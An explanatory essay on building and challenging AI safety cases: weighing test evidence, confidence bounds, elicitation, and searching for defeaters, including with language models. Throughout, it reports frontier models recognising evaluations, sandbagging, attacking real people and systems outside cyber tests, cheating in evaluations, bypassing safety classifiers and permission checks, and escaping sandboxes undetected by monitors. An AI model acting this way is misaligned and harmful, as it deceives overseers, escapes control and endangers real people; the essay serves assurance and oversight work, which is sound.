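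Evaluators sometimes conclude that a test provides only weak evidence. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A failed test keeps more of its weight than a pass. In the second version of the example, a safe model fails 5% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, so a failure lowers belief that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.2, while a pass raises it only to 0.54. A defender of the model could argue that it misbehaved only because it thought nobody real was involved. AISI had to consider this after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cyber test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly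 and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulated copies. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whether or not the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

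According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Either explanation would lead to good results, so more of the same kind will not show which is correct.

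### What a second piece of evidence adds

An author who already has one piece of evidence, E1, and is considering another, E2, can use an equation that Bloomfield and Rushby derive from the ordinary rules of probability:

P(C | E2 and E1) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises belief in the claim. The right side is large when E2 is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given E1 alone. For example, if a system has passed a thousand tests, another pass from the same set is expected and adds little support. An analysis of the program's code could still reveal problems after all those passes, so a good result from it adds more.

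The seven-day claim includes the sub-claim that staff can take the system offline within one day. Suppose a reviewer gives this sub-claim a probability of 0.5, and staff then succeed in a rehearsal that managers announced a week ahead. A capable team would succeed 95% of the time, but a team that could not cope with a real emergency might still succeed 60% of the time, because everyone has kept the day free. The reviewer's probability rises to 0.61. The managers then announce a second rehearsal. If a capable team would now succeed 98% of the time and an incapable one 95%, a second success raises the probability only to 0.62. If they instead hold the second rehearsal unannounced on a Sunday, a capable team might succeed 90% of the time and an incapable one 20%. Success would then raise the probability from 0.61 to 0.88. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the Sunday rehearsal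 is worth paying for. Staff in an announced rehearsal are in much the same position as a model that recognises a test, because both know they are being tested.

A review by another organisation doesn't always add independent evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, an independent evaluator. They worked solely from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their review can show whether the conclusions follow from the facts in the report. It adds little support for the facts themselves, because the reviewers had no other data to check the measurements against.

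Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses four kinds of evidence for one claim, that severe misalignment across many situations has not gone unnoticed. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. How Anthropic trained the current models also supports "somewhat unlikely", and their alignment assessment supports "unlikely". From all four together, the report concludes "very unlikely". This stronger verdict is reasonable only to the extent that the four could not all be wrong for the same reason. Experience with earlier models probably depends partly on tests that those models could also recognise, so it may share a weakness with the current assessment. Evidence about the training process does not depend on how the model behaves in a test, so it is more valuable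 here than the label "somewhat unlikely" suggests. How to combine probabilities across different claims is a separate problem, which is part of judging the whole argument.

### What a clean run of tests shows

A common piece of evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of real uses, and an evaluator tests n uses drawn independently and at random from them. The probability that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

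1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

If a system passes all 10,000 of its tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the system would pass them all less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be lower than the bound, or even zero.

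A small number of tests gives only a weak upper bound on the failure rate. Under the exact formula in the first line, one successful shutdown rehearsal rules out only failure rates above 95%. Twenty rehearsals without a failure lower the bound to about 14%.

Even many clean tests may be weak evidence if the system is widely used or the harm is severe. A service that handles ten million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still have a failure rate no higher than 3 in 10,000. The outline by Buhl and colleagues includes a yearly threshold of one in ten million. To support that threshold with clean tests alone, a developer would need about thirty million independent system-years of testing.

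Aircraft makers have to justify comparable claims, because some failures should not occur in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of a type. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up to provide it. Aviation engineers also analyse the program itself, which is seldom possible for a trained model. For the rarest harms, an AI developer therefore has to rely on something other than a count of successes, such as a limit on what the system can access.

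### Where the bound fails for AI

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the evaluator can tell when the model has failed one. Both assumptions are doubtful for a general-purpose model.

Nobody can randomly sample future uses that customers have not yet invented. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and consider software only as part of a specific aircraft with a specific purpose. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose. The prompts in a test set are also less independent than their number suggests. If an evaluator produces 10,000 prompts by rewording 50 scenarios, the results may provide little more evidence than 50 tests. If none of those 50 tests failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6%.

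A very low average failure rate can include a setting in which the failure is common, as two sets of figures from 2026 show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that confirmed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or roughly one per 120 million transcripts. All four happened during cyber evaluations in which Claude had been told that it had no internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in AISI's cyber test, where Mythos 5 had internet access and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The models and set-ups differ, so the two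 rates can't be compared directly.

Hostile users deliberately search for inputs that cause failures, so the assumption of random sampling doesn't hold. Once they find such an input, they can repeat it and share it. The effort an attack requires is therefore a more useful measure of safeguards than the average failure rate. AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but also reports that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The result supports a claim that attacks now take more effort, but counts against a claim that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker.

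For an inability argument, the main worry is *elicitation*, the evaluators' effort to bring out what a model can do. A model may score low because it lacks a skill, because it held back (*sandbagging*), or because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Bloomfield and Rushby use a playing-card example for a different problem, but it fits this one too. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red, even though the ace of hearts is red. In the same way, a low score makes it more likely that "the model tried its best and lacks the skill", but gives no reason to think that the model tried its best. Their remedy is to demand evidence for every part of such a claim, so a safety case needs separate evidence of good elicitation. The EU's Code of Practice has similar requirements. According to Apollo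 Research (2026), developers should use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and allow a safety margin for the limits of their assessments.

Even good elicitation can fail to establish a limit if the tests are too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks. Relying also on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Three months later, in September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, together with Anthropic's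 answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher there. These judgements may be sensible, but a safety case that cites them should not present them as measured limits.

Graders also make mistakes. If a grader notices only half of all failures, 10,000 apparently clean tests are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6 in 10,000. If it never recognises a particular kind of failure, no number of tests can provide evidence about that kind. Anthropic's first search for its cyber incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that turned out to have had internet access. One of the four incidents was in that set. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped with their own evaluation infrastructure, which a misaligned model could sabotage.

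An error can also make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats may complete a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the environment. In an inability argument, overstating capability is a cautious error because it makes the model look more dangerous. But if the claim is that a model can reliably check other models' code for sabotage, the same error makes an unsafe arrangement look safe.

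### What each kind of evidence can support

Behavioural tests directly support claims about what a model did in stated conditions, and they are useful for comparing models in the same conditions. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while the later Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the tendency. AISI cautioned that the models might have recognised the evaluation and that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. The comparison is probably more trustworthy than either rate alone, if the models recognise the test about equally often. Specialists disagree about how far such results extend to real use. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts interviewed differed on whether "honeypot" tests, which offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave, give meaningful evidence at all.

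Evidence for a claim about what people could do with a model's help should include tests with people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test that used simulated targets instead. A version of the model trained only to be helpful ran influence campaigns against them, and its score fell within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were not human and the test appeared *saturated*, meaning that scores were too close to the top to distinguish strong models.

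To assess biological risks, Anthropic asked experts to work on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions unaided, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first two results concern the model's usefulness and the last concerns whether the resulting plans would work, so they support different claims. The first two are also estimates of what people would have managed alone, which are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group.

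Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these figures and agrees that the model had probably not crossed Anthropic's next biological threshold, but he complains that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have counted as crossing it. If a developer would have reached the same verdict whatever the score, a dangerous model would have received that verdict too, which weakens it as evidence of safety. Developers can avoid this problem by writing down the deciding score before they run the study.

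Interpretability can support claims about why a model behaved as it did, which its behaviour alone often doesn't show. The experiment on Mythos Preview, for example, separated some of the effect of evaluation awareness from the model's other reasons for behaving well. Interpretability tools can also detect that a model recognises a test when its written reasoning never mentions it. They give much weaker support to the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because researchers can look only for internal signals they know how to identify. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 also depends on a judge's reading of those signals, so it needs a side-claim about the judge's accuracy.

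Process evidence concerns how the developer made and supervised the system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers checks on training environments, monitoring of training data and attempts to find gaps in that monitoring. Such evidence can support a claim that known causes of bad behaviour were absent or small, but it gives little assurance about causes nobody has thought of. It can also reveal when test results have become weaker evidence, because a model trained towards a test is likely to pass it whether or not it is safe. The same document considers the risk of "Goodharting", in which developers steer training by a measure until the measure no longer tracks what they care about.

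Monitoring records from deployment come closest to the conditions the claim covers. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no sandbagging or long-running deception, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the monitor would have noticed either one. The same system card describes the model as one of the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without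 an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The monitor read only the model's actions, AISI had turned the safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Even so, a month without alarms from such a monitor is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2 than it would have been about an earlier model.

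## Searching for reasons the argument might be wrong

A month without alarms may be weak evidence, and the people who worked on the safety case may not notice. Barrett and colleagues point out that writing a safety case is a form of motivated reasoning, because the writers want to show that the system is safe rather than simply find out whether it is. This motive can affect decisions that look purely technical. For example, a team that expects a model to be bad at hacking might test it on unusually difficult exercises, then treat its failure as confirmation.

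Bloomfield and Rushby want safety case authors to search for defeaters as systematically as safety engineers search for hazards, and to document the search in the case. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) observe that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are failure conditions that safety analysis already covers. They ask how much a separate search adds and what it costs. It is probably most useful for finding doubts about the argument itself. For example, a hazard analysis could easily leave out an unrepresentative test, because the test is not a failure of the system.

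### Three kinds of defeater

The classification comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The philosopher John Pollock studied *defeasible* reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable given what someone knows, but new information may force them to withdraw it. Suppose a visitor sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. The owner might say that she painted it white yesterday, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Or the visitor might notice a red lamp shining on the wall. The lamp removes the visitor's reason for thinking the wall is red, without giving a reason to think it is white. Pollock called the first kind of objection a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater. Later writers on argumentation added a separate category for attacks on the evidence.

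Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, applied all three to assurance cases in 2013. They illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin, and penguins can't fly.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat. (Bats do fly, so the conclusion happens to be true, but this argument gives no reason to believe it.)
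- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young to do so.

Goodenough and colleagues combined this with an idea from Francis Bacon that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had developed. According to this idea, a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. A successful test therefore supports a claim only when someone can say which doubt it removes. The resulting method is called *eliminative argumentation*. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other critical products, adopted it in 2018, although the company's six earlier assurance cases had all satisfied the auditors. The company believes the method makes a case "more honest", partly because people can doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

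Authors use slightly different terms. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper has only two categories, and counts evidence that is too weak or has a gap as undercutting.

Barrett and colleagues attach two defeaters to the seven-day argument. One is the doubt about whether monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day. It is an undermining defeater because it targets the monitoring evidence. They think it would probably survive investigation, because attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone noticed. Evidence of a novel attack that this developer's monitoring had taken three days to detect would be a rebutting defeater, since a single such attack contradicts the claim.

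The other defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. It is undercutting because it casts doubt on the inference from the rehearsal to a real emergency, not on whether the rehearsal succeeded. Barrett and colleagues describe it as potentially rebutting the side-claim that the rehearsal was representative. Both descriptions are correct because the inference depends on that side-claim. If a model recognises that it is being tested, that undercuts a good test result in the same way.

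The labels are mainly useful for deciding what kind of answer could address a doubt. Ten more successful rehearsals would not reduce the doubt about pressure, because that doubt does not concern the rehearsals' results.

### Saying how the failure would happen

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Such a defeater only restates the possibility that the claim is false, without indicating what to investigate. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, contrasts two doubts about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The first is that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims. The second is that the argument ignores incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives under a particular claim may be incomplete. The second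 is specific enough for an engineer to start investigating right away.

Gohar and colleagues give a fuller example, for a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. It combines radar, optical sensors and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, and the argument depends on these sources making up for one another's errors. The defeater is that in glare or partial cloud, the sensors can disagree, the system's confidence can fall, and it can alternate between "avoid" and "ignore". In two of eight test flights, such dips in confidence delayed the drone's evasive manoeuvres. A reader of this defeater knows which conditions to test and which component to examine.

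A useful defeater for the shutdown claim might be that the engineer on call needs a vice-president's approval to cut off paying customers, and that the rehearsal skipped this step. A reviewer could check this with a few phone calls, whereas "unless staff fail to take the system offline" would give them nothing specific to check.

A search can also be too strict about detail. Early on, people often have only vague suspicions, some of which turn out to be right. It seems sensible to write these down, try to work out a mechanism for each, and drop only those for which nobody can find one.

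### Searching within the team

Barrett and colleagues propose a search that begins inside the team and moves outwards. Before the search starts, the developer should recruit people from different professions. For the cyber example, these would include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and frontier AI specialists.

The most methodical search examines the argument node by node. Goodenough and colleagues look for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions in which each inference would fail. They apply this to the claim that the design of a medical device's keypad has dealt with the causes of entry errors. The claim would be false if the design didn't handle a user pressing two keys at once or one press registering twice. A supporting claim, that the key markings are unambiguous, rests partly on logs with no user errors. The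 logs may be inaccurate, and even accurate logs may come from too few trials or from atypical users.

This procedure is good at finding faults in what the author wrote down, but a branch the author left out has no node to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two searches that can help find missing branches. The first is to challenge whether each step is deductive, which leads people to ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. The second is to write a *counter-case*, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. Someone who had to argue that the developer could not take its system offline within seven days would soon think of the copies on customers' machines, which none of the sub-claims mentions.

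A checklist brings in lessons from other projects. Barrett and colleagues wrote one for cyber inability arguments, with four categories. The table gives one item from each category and illustrates how it might apply to the seven-day claim.

| Category | Item | Possible defeater for the seven-day claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious reasoning | Underestimating how long work will take | The team that would revise the safety case also supplied the five-day estimate |
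| Uncertainty about the future | Attackers with undisclosed AI tools | Such tools may not leave the traces that monitoring looks for |
| Gaps in completeness | Conflicts with assumptions in another safety case | A hospital's safety case assumes that the AI system will stay available |
| Cognitive biases | Considering only risks that come to mind easily | The team rehearsed only for an attack like one in the news |

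Checklists take little effort to use and tend to find familiar kinds of mistake, but they are likely to miss problems peculiar to the system unless people treat the items as prompts for further thought rather than boxes to tick. Some items on this list are also hard to use well. One is whether the team has mitigated "potential Black Swan Events", which are by definition events nobody expected. Another is whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, which it could do in a sentence without finding any defeaters.

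The team can also hold a *pre-mortem*, in which its members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's shutdown plan may find it easier to explain an imaginary failure. For example, they might imagine that the system is still running nine days after an attack began, perhaps because nobody senior wanted to declare an emergency or because the largest customer had asked for one more weekend. Pre-mortems are probably best at bringing out such organisational causes, which are easy to overlook in a diagram about protocols. But asking for the most likely reason may lead the team to pass over rare, severe failures. The participants also can't imagine a failure that depends on something none of them knows.

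### Challengers from outside the team

After the team's own search, the organisation appoints experts who did not help build the safety case to look for further defeaters. These internal challengers may know whether managers have overridden a protocol before, which an outsider might never learn. But they work for the same employer as the people they are criticising and probably share many of their assumptions. External challengers, such as testing organisations, government agencies and independent researchers, come last. The team revises the case after each round, so outsiders can concentrate on doubts that insiders did not raise.

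Barrett and colleagues call this the *dialectical method* and compare it to a trial. A defence lawyer does not have to be impartial, because the prosecutor's opposite bias should largely cancel theirs out. This works only if the sides are reasonably well matched. Prosecutors can compel people to produce evidence, whereas an outside challenger often sees only what the developer chooses to share. For instance, METR had only Anthropic's own report to work from when it reviewed the company's claims about misalignment.

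The evidence that outside challenge works is encouraging but thin. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system, in which reviewers found that the system was vulnerable to inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one participant's explanation of one success, and a review that missed a similar fault would be much less likely to be cited.

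*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic test. Three engineers from a Canadian safety company and a doctoral student wrote an eliminative argument for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. When a beam becomes unstable, the system diverts it into a large graphite block. One defeater was that a sufficiently concentrated beam could heat the block beyond its safe temperature. The team worked from public documents and took 91.9 days to produce an argument with 506 nodes. The argument included defeaters that the documents did not describe in detail. CERN's experts confirmed all of them and added only a handful.

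The result is good evidence that outsiders can raise valid doubts about a complex system. It is weaker evidence that they can find what insiders have missed, because CERN's engineers may have known about these problems without describing them publicly. Those engineers were also the only check on what the team had overlooked. The company had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012, so its staff started with knowledge that most outside challengers would lack.

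### Language models as challengers

The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). People searching that much material would like help from a language model. Gohar's group proposed an early tool for this, CoDefeater, in 2024. In initial trials on two systems, it produced some known defeaters and some feasible ones that people had not foreseen.

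Several early experiments measured how well a model could reproduce a list of defeaters that people had written. In one that Graydon and Lehman describe, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the human ones. But such examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. The score also measures usefulness poorly, because a valuable defeater that isn't on the human list doesn't raise it.

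Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) instead showed the output to the developers of two industrial assurance cases, for the collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers confirmed 25% of 171 generated defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. In a later summary, Viger put the share that was irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair at only about 5%. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, which makes it possible to investigate them. But the developers confirmed only 25% of the total, so at least half of these concrete defeaters did not persuade them.

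Viger also reports a trial in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They adopted about 32% of its suggestions and found it especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. People and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, about 23% and 30% respectively. This is probably the best argument for using a model, since it can be useful even if it is no better than a person.

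Viger considers false alarms fairly harmless because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, which is true of a single defeater, but someone has to read them all. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims from HARDENS, a project on software for nuclear safety. Both produced doubts about whether the requirements were complete and the compiler was correct. Gemini's output also included doubts about the logic of the assurance case, and ChatGPT's included the risk that verification tools can create false confidence. The search found the general class of what Bloomfield considered the key defeater, but not the defeater itself. He thought the dialogue helped him understand the case, but he called the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that a flood of suggestions can displace actual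 thinking.

Even grading the suggestions is difficult. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores that two expert reviewers had given to the 171 defeaters. Each reviewer had separately scored each defeater's account of what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered, from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). The highest agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.442, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the "why" scores on the cruise control system, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance would have produced about 57%, because both reviewers gave a 2 to most of them, so kappa was slightly below zero. Kappa can be low when scores are this concentrated, even if reviewers often agree, but it would still be unwise to rely on one person's judgement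 about which suggestions to discard.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean it reproduced the human labels perfectly. They trained it on defeaters that the two reviewers agreed about, so the result mainly shows that a program can imitate those reviewers. It does not establish that the defeaters with high scores are the ones that matter for safety.

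Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments in May 2025 and concluded that none had demonstrated efficacy. They suggest comparing models with people who have a good checklist, since a model may offer little beyond the common patterns of defeaters it has learned. The experiments described here used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably find more defeaters. However, if the safety case is about the model doing the search or a close relative, a misaligned model might leave out a defeater that would stop the release. People or an unrelated model should therefore search as well.

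### Judging whether the search was thorough

The number of defeaters found is a poor measure of thoroughness. Goodenough and colleagues count how many a team has eliminated, so that "4|6" means four out of six. They call this a "Baconian probability", but it does not measure how likely the claim is to be true. A team that searched for an hour and eliminated all six defeaters it found would score 6|6, while a more diligent team might score 45|50 and have a much better argument. Counting can also encourage what Gohar and colleagues call *defeater hacking*, in which authors include or omit defeaters selectively so that the case looks robust. For example, an author could list and answer thirty trivial defeaters but omit a serious one.

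Bloomfield tried a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later see what share of a new catch has tags. Suppose one challenger finds 20 defeaters, another independently finds 15, and six are on both lists:

1. The first challenger found 6 of the second's 15 defeaters, or 40%.
2. If the second list is a fair sample of all the defeaters, the first challenger found about 40% of them all.
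3. The first challenger found 20, so the total is about 20 / 0.4 = 50.

The lists contain 29 different defeaters, so about 21 remain to be found. The estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared items. For the two chatbots, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 defeaters, compared with about 40 on the overall list. He described the exercise as speculative and the numbers as "not meaningful".

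The method assumes that the searches are independent, but models trained on much the same text are likely to find the same doubts. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. If two models produced identical lists, the formula would imply that nothing remained to be found, even if both had missed the same doubts. The result also depends on what counts as a match. If a reviewer counted two more pairs in the example as matches, the estimate would fall from 50 to about 38.

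The search itself gives better signs of how thorough it was. If outside challengers quickly find serious defeaters, the internal rounds were probably not thorough. A developer could also remove an important side-claim from a copy of the argument, without telling the challengers, and see whether they notice. Missing the gap would be a reason to doubt their search, though noticing it would show only that they can find that kind of fault. Knowing who searched, what expertise they had and which parts they examined also helps readers spot omissions, such as a shutdown branch that nobody with experience of running a data centre looked at.

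Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for stopping the search is *indefeasibility*, which means the searchers have dealt with doubts so completely that they cannot imagine new information that would change their conclusion. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what the searchers can imagine, so a team with a narrow perspective could stop too early.

No method can prove that a search is complete. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges this about eliminative argumentation. The keypad example relies on the inference that the design is safe once the team has dealt with every identified error. An obvious defeater is that the team may have missed some errors. Evidence of a careful search could answer this doubt, but the quality of that evidence could then be doubted too. Goodenough and colleagues accept that this could continue forever, and that most people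 find it disturbing at first. In practice, they stop where no further doubt seems credible, and mark that place in the diagram with a shaded circle so that a later reader can disagree.

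## Recording each doubt and answering it

A search for defeaters produces a list of doubts, and someone has to decide how each one affects the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out a procedure for this, with rules precise enough for a computer program to apply.

### From a suspicion to a verdict

A reviewer first attaches a note to whatever part of the argument looks wrong. The note can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Whoever investigates it either dismisses the worry or sharpens it into a specific claim, such as "the rehearsal left out the vice-president's approval". A small argument called a *subcase* can then support this claim with evidence, as in any other part of the safety case.

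If the investigators show that the defeater is false, they have *refuted* it. If they show that it is true, they have *sustained* it, and the author must change the safety case and possibly the system, unless the remaining risk is small enough to accept. If they can do neither, the defeater stays open. After a repair, the author can keep the old defeater in the file, mark it as addressed, and note what was wrong and what changed. Without the note, later readers would probably be puzzled by an objection to an argument that no longer exists.

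Some specialists prefer to leave this history out of the finished document. Bloomfield and co-authors quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can show or hide the defeaters. Keeping them seems particularly worthwhile for AI systems, because reviewers of the next version will probably have many of the same doubts.

### How a doubt affects the claims above it

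Assurance 2.0 gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim may well be true, but the argument has not established it. Most defeaters are *exploratory*, meaning they give some reason to question part of the argument. An *exact* defeater is the negation of the claim it attacks, such as "monitoring does not detect every novel attack within one day".

| Result of the investigation | Claim under an exploratory defeater | Claim under an exact defeater |
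|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Keeps the value it would have had without the defeater | True |
| Sustained | Unsupported | False |
| Left open | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A claim normally counts as true only if its side-claim and all its sub-claims are true, so lack of support passes upwards. In the seven-day example, an open doubt about monitoring leaves the detection claim unsupported, and then in turn the seven-day claim, the claim about novel attacks and the top claim about cyber risk. One person can therefore hold up the whole case by writing "I'm not sure about this". The rule is strict, but nobody knows whether a doubt is serious until someone investigates it.

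When a supporting claim is false, the claim above it may still be true. Suppose investigators find a novel attack that monitoring took three days to detect, so the claim about one-day detection is false. The seven-day claim could still be true, because if staff revised the safety case in two days and shut the system down in one, they would have finished in six. The argument established only that one-day detection, together with the other conditions, is enough to meet the limit. Concluding that slower detection must break the limit would be the fallacy of *denying the antecedent*. The seven-day claim is now unsupported, so the author has to find another argument for it.

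Goal Structuring Notation has a "dialectic extension" for the same purpose. A challenge is a special arrow that can point to another arrow as well as to a box, so a reviewer can attack the link between a goal and its support. A large X marks whatever the challenge has refuted. There is no "unsupported" value, and the standard leaves experts to judge how much of the rest of the argument is affected. According to the standard, authors will more often restructure the argument at that point. They can also choose whether to include the challenges in the finished diagram.

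With expert judgement, a trivial doubt need not hold up a case. But the expert may be the person who wrote the case and wants to finish it. Assurance 2.0 removes this discretion, but it treats trivial and grave open doubts alike until someone has dealt with them.

### Ways to answer a doubt

One doubt might be that the engineer on call needs a vice-president's approval to cut off paying customers. If the company's emergency policy lets the engineer act alone, the developer can cite it to refute the doubt. If the policy does require approval, the developer could add evidence that approval comes quickly by including this step in an unannounced rehearsal.

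The author could also add an assumption that the argument left out, such as "a vice-president is always reachable within an hour". Bloomfield and Rushby compare such omissions to what the philosopher Slavoj Žižek called "unknown knowns", things people presuppose without realising it. Adding the assumption is often fairly easy because it leaves the rest of the argument unchanged, though the new claim may need its own support.

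Narrowing a claim helps only if it is still strong enough to support the claim above it. "Offline within ten days" is easier to defend than "offline within seven", but the accompanying claim about harm covers only seven days of losses, so the author would have to redo that argument for the longer period.

Changing the system is often more expensive, but it can remove the problem itself. To answer the doubt that managers might resist a shutdown, Barrett and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could oversee shutdown decisions. For the doubt about monitoring, they suggest reducing the system's ability to cause novel attacks and then testing it again. Developers can sometimes also add a runtime monitor, which detects a dangerous condition during operation and prevents it from causing harm.

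A *second-level* defeater attacks the answer to a doubt. Merely replying that the objection is wrong restates the original claim, so the attack has to add new information. For example, the emergency policy may date from before a reorganisation, and nobody may now hold the authority it grants. If so, the policy no longer refutes the doubt, and the seven-day claim is unsupported again.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate several levels of doubt with a newly installed electric light. The argument that it works covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer objects that each of these might work now but fail soon. The bulb turns out to be a long-lasting LED, which refutes that part of the objection. But nobody has established how long the switch and wiring will last, so the objection remains open. The sensible response is to rewrite the original claim to say how long the light must work,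 and then argue for the revised claim.

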